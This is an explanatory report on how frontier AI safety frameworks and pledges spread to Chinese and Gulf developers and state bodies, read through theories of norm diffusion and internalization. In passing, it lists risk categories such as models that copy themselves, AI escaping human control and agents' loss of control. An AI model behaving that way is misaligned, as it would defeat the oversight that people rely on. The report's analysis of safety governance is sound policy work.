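# How Frontier AI Safety Commitments Spread to China and the Gulf: Norm Diffusion and Localization

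## Capability-threshold frameworks and who has adopted them

Frontier AI safety commitments are voluntary promises by developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in their models, such as help with building biological weapons, and to act on what they find. The practice began in 2023 with a handful of organizations in California. By December 2026, companies, a research laboratory and a state standards committee in China had signed or written versions of these commitments, as had two organizations in the United Arab Emirates. Scholars of international relations call this norm diffusion, the spread of a rule of conduct from the community where it began to others. The rule often changes as it spreads. When local actors deliberately rebuild it to suit norms and priorities they already hold, scholars call the change localization.

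A norm is a shared expectation within a community about how its members ought to behave. A company can announce a safety policy on its own, but a norm exists when other members of the community expect the behavior and would treat its absence as a failing that needs an excuse. A rough test for a norm is how others react when somebody breaks a promise. If rivals, customers and officials want to know why, the expectation is probably real.

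Adopting a capability-threshold framework here means having and following a published plan that names dangerous capabilities and the measures the developer will take when a model reaches them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A framework with this threshold would require safeguards that keep the instructions from users to be in place before such a model is released. The developer sets the threshold in advance and tests each new model against it. Models below the threshold can be released with ordinary precautions, but a model that reaches it must wait until the stronger safeguards are ready, however long that takes.

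Developers could instead base thresholds on other measures, such as the amount of computing power used in training or an estimated probability of catastrophe. The Forum argues that capabilities are more directly linked to possible harm than computing power is, and are currently easier to measure than the probability of harm. But a capability test can miss what happens after release. The same model may be fairly harmless when offered through a monitored service but dangerous as a free download, which matters for developers in China and Abu Dhabi that give their models away.

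METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these policies to September 2023. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, promoted such policies that autumn, while Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that November. This report uses "threshold norm" for the resulting expectation that frontier developers will have such a framework and follow it.

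### What the signatories promised at Seoul

The idea became an international promise on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen organizations that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Most were American, one was the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and none were Saudi. The two from Abu Dhabi were the AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center that builds language models and releases them openly.

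The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the signatory chose them, and give specific examples. It would also describe the signatory's safeguards and what the signatory would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the signatory would not develop or deploy the model.

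The Seoul commitments left room for some local variation. Companies set their own thresholds, which could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore meet the commitments without writing a capability-threshold framework in the strict sense. Companies could also withhold some details from the public for security or commercial reasons. They were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". An organization's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which is China for Zhipu and the UAE for G42 and TII.

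Outsiders could check the deadline more easily than the rest of the commitments. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February, four days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic also joined the commitments the next day. METR's December 2025 list of published policies included G42, Nvidia and Magic, but not TII or any of the three Chinese signatories. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Inflection were also missing, so signing without publishing was not limited to Chinese and Gulf companies.

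The best-known frameworks are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

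### Pledges, model frameworks and state guidance

In China, companies then made pledges, research institutes proposed template frameworks for others, and state bodies issued guidance. Counting all of these as "Chinese adoption" obscures the fact that only the companies are making promises about their own models.

The largest set of company pledges came from outside the Seoul process. The organizers of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), but only Zhipu signed. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, endorsed the domestic AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu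 among the signatories, as well as MiniMax and 01.AI, which had not yet joined the Seoul list. The companies promised safety teams, testing before release, protection of data and infrastructure, more transparency and research on frontier risks, but they committed to much less on thresholds than the Seoul signatories had.

"Industry self-regulation" means something a little different in China than in California, because the Alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry and closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the ministry's think tanks. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, writes in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that CAICT then asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk,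 and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Singer adds that earlier recommendations from the Alliance contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that signed may well have thought they were getting an early look at regulation.

An updated version in July 2025 added five signatories, bringing the total to twenty-two. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the new signatories as Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. These companies are better known for phones, cybersecurity and telecom equipment than for frontier models, so their addition is weak evidence that the threshold norm had reached more frontier developers. CAICT and the Alliance also published 43 common practices online, but Concordia AI found them too generic to reveal much about any single company.

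Writing a framework takes more work than signing a shared text, and G42 wrote its own in collaboration with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, according to G42's summary page. DeepSeek, which was not among the Seoul signatories, released an internal policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), three risk tiers for the company's unreleased models, and a procedure for approving releases. The policy is much closer to a capability-threshold framework than anything in the 2024 pledge, but it is only days old, and there is no record yet of DeepSeek holding back a model under it.

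The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, took a different route in July 2025. With Concordia AI it wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for developers of general-purpose models in general. It has red lines and earlier warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves, and a companion report tested eighteen leading models against them. In form it looks a lot like the Western frameworks. But an institute that proposes red lines does not commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to stop at them. (TII is the confusing case, a research institute by name that signed at Seoul as a developer.)

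State guidance has a wider scope and a different kind of force. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, has issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The first was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic program for AI, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The second added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). TC260 produced the third under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers risks ranging from false outputs and poor training data to AI that escapes human control, and grades risk partly by where and how widely people use a system.

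None of this is compulsory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A Chinese company therefore has a reason to heed version 3.0 whether or not it accepts the threshold norm.

The same organizations appear in all three roles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second state framework lists Alibaba and Huawei, both signatories of the industry pledge, in its acknowledgments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped CAICT launch the updated pledge, according to a Chinese technology news report, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025). The ten entries below therefore reflect fewer than ten independent decisions to adopt.

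### The record by date

| Date | Adopter | What it did | Type of act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Zhipu (now Z.ai), G42, TII | Signed the Seoul commitments | Company or developer pledge | UK government |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Issued AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | State guidance | SESEC |
| 24 December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments | Company pledge | Concordia AI |
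| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Published its own framework | Company framework | G42 |
| 7 February 2025 | MiniMax, 01.AI | Joined the Seoul commitments | Company pledge | MLex |
| 26 July 2025 | AI Industry Alliance and CAICT, with five new signatories | Updated the Chinese commitments | Company pledge | Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Institute's model framework | Concordia AI |
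| 15 September 2025 | TC260 | Issued version 2.0 | State guidance | SESEC |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Issued version 3.0 | State guidance | Xinhua |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek | Released its own risk management policy | Company framework | Yicai Global |

Several of these dates fall close to international events. G42, MiniMax and 01.AI all acted in the week before the Paris summit, and the updated Chinese pledge came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with foreign scientists present. The adopters may have wanted an audience, or they may just as easily have been using the events as deadlines to finish their documents.

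The adopters' own statements also do little to show whether they accepted the norm, copied its form, adapted it for their own ends, or responded to a reward. At Seoul, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a responsibility to align AI with human values, and G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, spoke of pride in joining a coalition for safe AI. A company might say such things out of conviction or for good publicity. On the government side, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents the country in international safety discussions, mainly because it wanted to take part globally, even though Chinese leaders had also signaled concern about safety. Motives can be mixed, and a ministry and a start-up can endorse the same text for different reasons.

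## Norm emergence and cascade

Because the motives in this record are so mixed, it suits a theory in which motives change as a norm spreads. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes such a theory, with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. It draws mainly on the campaigns for women's suffrage and for the laws of war. The actors, motives and methods differ at each stage, so an early adopter and a late adopter may sign the same text for different reasons.

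### The life cycle of a norm

Norm entrepreneurs, people or organizations that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm, dominate the first stage. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. At the time, armies treated captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his allies had to convince commanders that they could spare both and still win. Norm entrepreneurs mostly act from empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They need an organization to work from, and most eventually need governments to endorse the norm.

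A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. Women's suffrage took from 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. Until 1930 countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but after that they did so without any domestic pressure.

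The campaign against landmines went much faster. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and 124 joined the Ottawa treaty that December.

A critical state is one whose support a norm needs to achieve its purpose. France and Britain produced landmines, so their support for the treaty banning them in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The norm cascaded even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

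During a cascade, the states that already follow the norm pressure the rest through praise, criticism and sometimes material rewards or penalties. Governments give in because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. Legitimacy abroad also helps them at home, since citizens judge their own government partly by comparison with others. In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically.

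Finnemore and Sikkink called their ideas about critical mass tentative and said that nobody had a theory of why norms tip. Many norms never do. The temperance movement, for example, had many of the same organizers as the suffrage movement but failed. Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) place the life cycle among the initial models of the 1990s, which later research has moved beyond. It is still worth applying here because it makes a testable prediction that adoption speeds up after the tipping point and no longer depends on local campaigners.

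### Who did the persuading

METR introduced the idea behind the threshold norm in 2023 and is clearly one of the norm's entrepreneurs. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a framework, followed by the Seoul signatories that have not. *Published company policies*, also from METR, adds sample frameworks and an offer to help developers write their own, though METR stresses that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

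SaferAI, which along with METR helped G42 with its framework, grades companies' safety frameworks. Its *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute has since used SaferAI's scheme for its own grades.

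Concordia AI does similar work inside China. It co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's model framework, and it also praises labs. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that when Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. This role resembles one described by Finnemore and Sikkink, in which local advocates often use an international norm to strengthen their position in domestic debates.

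The British and South Korean governments provided the platform and the deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, calling the agreement "a world first". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the summits turned from safety toward investment and adoption. The February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in India was called the AI Impact Summit. The threshold norm thus lost its main international platform about nine months after Seoul.

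Anthropic is a more unusual norm entrepreneur because it also sells the AI models that the norm would govern. It proposed a transparency framework to legislators and endorsed California's law. It still fits the category, since norm entrepreneurs often act on a new understanding of their own interests. Anthropic may believe both that frameworks reduce risk and that it would do well in a market where every developer needs one.

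### Four ways a practice can spread

Norms can spread by routes other than persuasion and peer pressure. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberal policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when one government's choices depend systematically on earlier choices elsewhere. Without diffusion, similar safety plans would mean that AI developers had each responded to the same dangers at about the same time, without reading each other's plans. Simmons and her colleagues describe four mechanisms of diffusion (coercion, competition, learning and emulation), and Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion*, a later review, keeps the same four.

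Under coercion, a stronger party changes a weaker party's incentives until the weaker one adopts a policy. To show this, a researcher has to identify the stronger party, establish that it wanted the policy and trace how its pressure reached the adopter. For example, a government might make AI developers' access to its market or to advanced chip exports depend on a published framework. The developers most dependent on that government should then adopt first. Coercion can also be soft, as when a powerful group writes a standard and others find it easiest to coordinate around it. The later signatories may have done this with the Seoul text.

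Competition spreads a norm when a company adopts it because a direct rival has done so and it fears losing customers or investors. If competition is the cause, adoption should follow that of a company's closest competitors, whatever the industry as a whole is doing. Cohere sells to businesses, and METR notes that its framework deals mainly with risks to those customers, so Cohere could plausibly push other business suppliers to write one. Competition can also weaken a norm. The Future of Life Institute found that some developers now make their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do.

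Learning means that other people's experience changes an adopter's beliefs about what works. If learning drives diffusion, visible success in one place should make adoption more likely elsewhere. Success in frontier safety is hard to see because it means that no catastrophe happens. Developers can still learn narrower things, such as how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. CAICT gave Chinese companies a way to learn such methods when it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

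Emulation is copying what respected peers do, with little regard for whether it works. If safety commitments spread this way, we would expect companies to borrow wording and to adopt commitments even when their models are far from any threshold. The Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese industry pledge and the Seoul commitments use similar language about red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), transparency and internal safety structures. But a company that was carefully learning from others, or one under pressure, would also borrow good wording, so the similarity doesn't show that emulation was the cause.

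CSIS offers better evidence on how the Western rules came to look alike, arguing that they evolved together because the same few companies, researchers and nonprofits worked on all of them. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported a California bill that failed and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Norms probably spread through such a network more by learning and emulation than by coercion. CSIS adds that the Global South was not represented, which suggests that most countries outside this circle will encounter the norm when it is nearly settled.

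### Has the norm tipped?

METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, including G42's but none from China. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine leading developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found frameworks at five, all already on METR's list. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had none. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 brings the total to at least thirteen, assuming no developer has withdrawn its framework.

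How large a share thirteen represents depends on which companies count as frontier developers, and there is no agreed list. One possible list combines the twenty Seoul signatories with the nine leading Chinese developers covered in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It contains twenty-seven companies, because Z.ai and MiniMax are in both groups.

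| Population | What counts as adoption | Adopters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Seoul signatories | Published framework | 12 | 60% |
| 20 Seoul signatories | Published framework with capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| 9 developers graded by the Future of Life Institute | Published framework, including DeepSeek's | 6 | 67% |
| 27 developers on the combined list | Published framework | 13 | 48% |
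| 9 leading Chinese developers | Published framework | 1 | 11% |
| About 200 states | Membership of the EU, whose rules call for frameworks | 27 | 14% |

Sixty percent of the Seoul signatories have published, well over a third, but all of them had promised to, so the figure measures how many kept a promise more than how far the norm has spread. Chinese developers and the world's states are both still far below a third.

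Counting all countries may be unfair in the other direction, since most have no frontier developer to regulate. The twenty-seven developers come from only six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE and China. Two of these would meet the one-third threshold. EU law covers France, but the United States has laws only in a few states and none at the federal level, so the result could depend on whether a state law such as California's counts as national adoption. The one-third rule isn't useful with so few countries.

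Speed is a better test, because sudden acceleration after 1930 and after May 1997 made those cases look like cascades. Here the pattern looks more like companies meeting a deadline. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, but the Paris deadline fell in between, and several companies published within days of it. A cascade should have brought in the remaining companies after Paris. Instead, the list stayed at twelve for the rest of 2025, and DeepSeek is the only clear addition since.

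The content of the policies did change in 2025. Between March and December, the number with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. All twelve now had some form of accountability, up from ten, by METR's count. Companies that already had policies went somewhat further, but hardly any others adopted one. On this evidence, the norm reached a tipping point, if at all, only among the mostly Western companies that signed at Seoul, and it is still emerging in China.

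### Companies, laws and pledges

This account applies a model of states to companies, which differ in important ways. A state will usually still exist in twenty years, and its citizens compare it with other states. A company answers to customers, investors, staff and regulators, and new management can quickly drop a policy. There are also far fewer companies involved. The one-third figure came from populations of about sixty states in 1930 and 180 in 1997. A third of twenty companies is about seven, few enough that the British government could perhaps have persuaded each one individually within a week.

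Still, this theory defines a norm as a standard for actors with a given identity, and that identity can be "frontier developer" as well as "liberal state." Finnemore and Sikkink cite activists who lobby companies directly instead of governments, as environmentalists did over McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes. The pressures they describe (legitimacy, conformity and esteem) probably affect companies too, but there is no particular reason to apply the one-third figure to companies.

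Law is the bigger problem. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, though some provisions take effect later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Under the law, developers that use extremely large amounts of computing power and earn over $500 million a year must create, implement and publish a framework, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same size test, and Illinois has approved a bill that also requires outside evaluation.

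The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of developers of the largest models in general terms. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail, including a commitment by signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. So when a large American developer updates its safety framework in 2026, it may just be complying with the law.

Part of the argument still holds, because all twelve frameworks were public by March 2025, six months before California's governor signed SB 53, so they can't have been compliance with that law. Companies could already see European rules coming, though, since the EU had enacted the AI Act in June 2024. CSIS also found that modest state bills which mirrored industry practice became law while heavier ones failed. Legislators were largely writing down what leading companies already did. This is consistent with the life cycle, in which writing a norm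 into formal rules is a normal part of its spread and makes violations easier to identify.

The laws change which evidence is informative. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which the scaling policy's thresholds leave out, according to the Future of Life Institute. SB 53 explains why Anthropic has the compliance framework but not why it keeps the scaling policy, which it may do out of conviction or for its reputation. Adoption by companies that no such law covers is more informative. Even DeepSeek is an imperfect example, because the EU's rules apply to any developer that markets a large model in Europe, wherever it is based.

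Companies that signed China's domestic pledge have followed through on it far less than the Seoul signatories have on theirs. Of the twenty-two Chinese signatories, only DeepSeek has released a policy of its own.

Published test results are rarer still. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review reports that 31 of them had a published safety result that reviewers could match to the specific model, and that only nine had one by launch. These figures call for some caution because the sample includes models from before the norm existed and companies may have run tests in private. Even so, Chinese signatures do not show adoption of the threshold norm.

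Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from compliance with it, and they treat the excuses people make for breaking a norm as evidence that it exists. The United States, for example, kept its landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which showed that it recognized a norm against them.

A few of the missing signatories behaved a bit like this. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is quite what the company had promised, but a company that felt no expectation would probably not have published anything. Z.ai completed the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so Z.ai may accept that outsiders are entitled to ask. This is weak evidence of a norm, but it is stronger evidence than a signature.

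### What would make China a critical state

By the landmine standard, China is critical if, without its participation, the threshold norm can't keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach. If a Chinese developer built a model that crossed a threshold and released it as a free download, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards would do little good, because anyone they stopped could use the Chinese model.

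China may already meet the first half of that condition. Z.ai claimed in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defense, and the skills used to find and fix security holes can also help attackers find them. The second half depends on policy. Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has argued that AI security comes from openness. At the time, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Such limits would make China less critical for preventing misuse abroad, even if no Chinese company adopted a threshold.

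The landmine treaty can partly succeed without the United States, which refused to join, because each country that gives up mines makes some ground safer. But when AI models can be downloaded, a single holdout can undo much of what everyone else has done. The threshold norm could therefore cascade through the West and the Gulf without China and still fail to achieve its purpose.

China could also be critical, as South Africa was, because of its standing with other governments. Countries that would ignore a rule from California might accept one that Beijing had endorsed.

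For now the critical actors are probably a few companies, above all DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Chinese state could bind all of them at once, and it has described the danger in terms familiar to Western labs. The preface to version 3.0 of TC260's framework warns that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement and may outrun human foresight and control. But the framework is voluntary, and its first priority is to promote AI innovation. China would have adopted the norm as a state, and not just through its companies, if it required developers to hold back any model that reached a stated capability until the safeguards were in place.

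## Internalization

An actor has internalized a norm when it follows the norm because it accepts it as right or takes it for granted, even when nobody is watching. This is probably the explanation for adoption that safety advocates most hope is true, but it is hard to confirm from what companies and officials say. Even a Chinese law that made developers hold back dangerous models would not show whether anyone bound by it thought the rule was right.

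### Learning a role and accepting a norm

Internalization is the last step of socialization, which *Socialization and violence* (Checkel 2017) defines as the process by which actors take on a community's norms and rules. Checkel's earlier *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) describes three mechanisms of socialization. An actor may follow a norm because it has calculated that doing so benefits it. It may play a role, learning what others expect of someone in its position and doing it, whether or not it agrees. Or others may persuade it that the norm is right.

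Checkel counts role learning and acceptance as two types of socialization, but not calculation alone. An engineer who tests whether each new model could help someone make bioweapons, because safety teams at serious labs do that, has learned a role. An engineer who would protest if a manager canceled the test has accepted the norm. Under the definition used here, role learning is internalization only once the test has become so routine that nobody thinks of skipping it.

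*Social States* (Johnston, 2008) makes similar distinctions in a study of Chinese diplomats from 1980 to 2000, in settings such as the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban talks and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in Asia. Some diplomats engaged in mimicking, which means copying others to get by as a newcomer in an unfamiliar setting. This differs from strategic mimicry, in which the actor copies deliberately for advantage. Some responded to social influence, conforming to win approval or avoid embarrassment. Others were persuaded and changed their minds about what China should want.

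Johnston concluded that increasing contact with these institutions led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative and constraining commitments, even though these did not increase China's relative power. This is encouraging for efforts to spread AI safety norms through meetings. But a government's acceptance of real limits does not prove that anyone was persuaded, because social influence can also lead it to accept them.

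Motives can also change over time. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink developed the spiral model to explain how governments that abuse human rights come to respect them. Governments mostly adapt for advantage at first, according to Risse and Sikkink's *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices* (1999). Argument and persuasion matter more later, followed by habit.

The model has five phases, which *Introduction and overview* (Risse and Ropp, 2013) restates. A government begins with repression. When outside groups publicize the abuses, it moves to denial and rejects the norm's validity. It then makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners or signing a treaty, to quiet its critics. Leaders think they give up little by making these concessions, but local campaigners can use them to organize and demand more. If the campaigners succeed, the norm gains prescriptive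 status: the government changes its laws, sets up new institutions and routinely refers to the norm. The final phase is rule-consistent behavior, or sustained compliance.

An insincere signature can therefore still lead to compliance. Risse and Ropp distinguish compliance from commitment, in which an actor accepts a norm as binding on itself, and admit that their original model did not adequately explain how actors move from commitment to compliance. Critics also objected that the model portrayed progress as too linear. It assumed a core of countries that obeyed the norm themselves, and it did not cover powerful states such as China.

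AI safety diplomacy soon ran into that last difficulty. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China policy, recalls that Beijing was unreceptive when the Biden administration first proposed AI safety as a topic for the two presidents. Beijing later agreed because it saw little downside. This looks like a tactical concession. The Trump administration then took office and at first dismissed the subject, so for a time the government that had pressed the norm on China no longer supported it.

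### Signs that outsiders can check

Risse and Sikkink ask why soldiers who once ordered executions stop ordering them. The soldiers may now think the killings are wrong, or they may fear punishment or want foreign aid restored, and Risse and Sikkink concede that researchers often cannot tell which. It is also often hard to tell whether AI developers believe in the safety commitments they sign, but some behavior is better evidence of belief than signing one.

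| Indicator | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without an audience | Tests and safeguards that a developer does not advertise | They may serve product quality or a regulator |
| Acceptance of cost | A delayed release or lost customers | The delay may have a technical or commercial cause |
| Budgets and staff | People paid to test for dangerous capabilities, with a say over releases | A department's title may cover other work |
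| Criticism of violators | Rebukes of developers that ignore a threshold, including domestic ones | Criticizing a foreign rival is cheap |
| Binding rules | Laws or enforceable standards that require thresholds | A state can bind companies that disagree |

The strongest evidence of internalization is safety practices that an actor doesn't publicize and sacrifices it makes for safety, because an actor interested only in appearances gains little from either. In China, the clearest candidate for such a sacrifice is Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3.

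The case that Chinese actors are internalizing the threshold norm has four premises:

1. Influential Chinese experts believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Their concern has reached the officials who make policy.
3. Chinese institutes and companies test for dangerous capabilities without a foreign audience, which they would be less likely to do if they thought the risks imaginary.
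4. The results affect which models developers release.

The evidence gets thinner with each premise.

### Experts and their networks

There is little doubt about the first premise. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings of existential risk. He says similar things at home. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him telling a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, signed two of the Dialogues' first three statements. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

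Chinese experts' general worry about control was partly homegrown. Technical experts in China were worrying about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, and in 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue called for AI to remain under human control at all times, two years before METR promoted the first threshold frameworks. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) points out that influence can run in both directions, which makes it hard to say who is socializing whom. Chinese experts took more specific ideas from abroad, such as a national institute that tests frontier models.

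Singer and colleagues trace how the idea of a national AI safety institute spread to China. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the first summit in November 2023, with Chinese scientists and officials present. In June 2024, several Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and some put up websites. These groups may have believed in the idea, but they may also have wanted the prestige of representing China.

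The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its supporters include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The launch was a real victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years, but it is much weaker as evidence of internalization by the Chinese state. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and now has more than 100 full-time staff, but in June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its relationship to the government and its domestic mandate were unclear. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models, although some of its member institutes already did such work.

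Much of the association's presentation was aimed at foreigners. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. A proposal it circulated in Paris also differs between the two languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. This may just be loose translation, but it omits the word most important to the threshold norm.

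Chinese readers beyond this small circle also know the Western arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland sources on four American essays about advanced AI, including "AI 2027" and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Coverage of those two probably reached more than a million readers. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it was a central theme of all four essays. One near-complete translation of Amodei's essay omitted the paragraph naming the Communist Party as a threat. But the coverage generally kept the warnings about losing control of AI.

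AI Frontiers argues that academics, journalists and company researchers could carry these ideas into Chinese regulation. That is plausible, but 85% of the sources took no position on the essays they covered. The sources are good evidence that educated Chinese readers have encountered the argument, but little evidence of how many accept it.

### What officials say and require

Senior Chinese officials have talked about AI risk more often since 2024. Some of these statements, such as vice premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, were for foreign audiences. Concordia AI reports that he called AI risk a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes on a car. Statements to a domestic audience are better evidence of belief. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. Singer and colleagues note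 that the official summary warned of unprecedented risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Since then the concern has become more specific. The Carnegie Endowment found that the second state framework covered catastrophic risk in more depth than the first. In May 2026, rules on AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots, listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and called for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. That July, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

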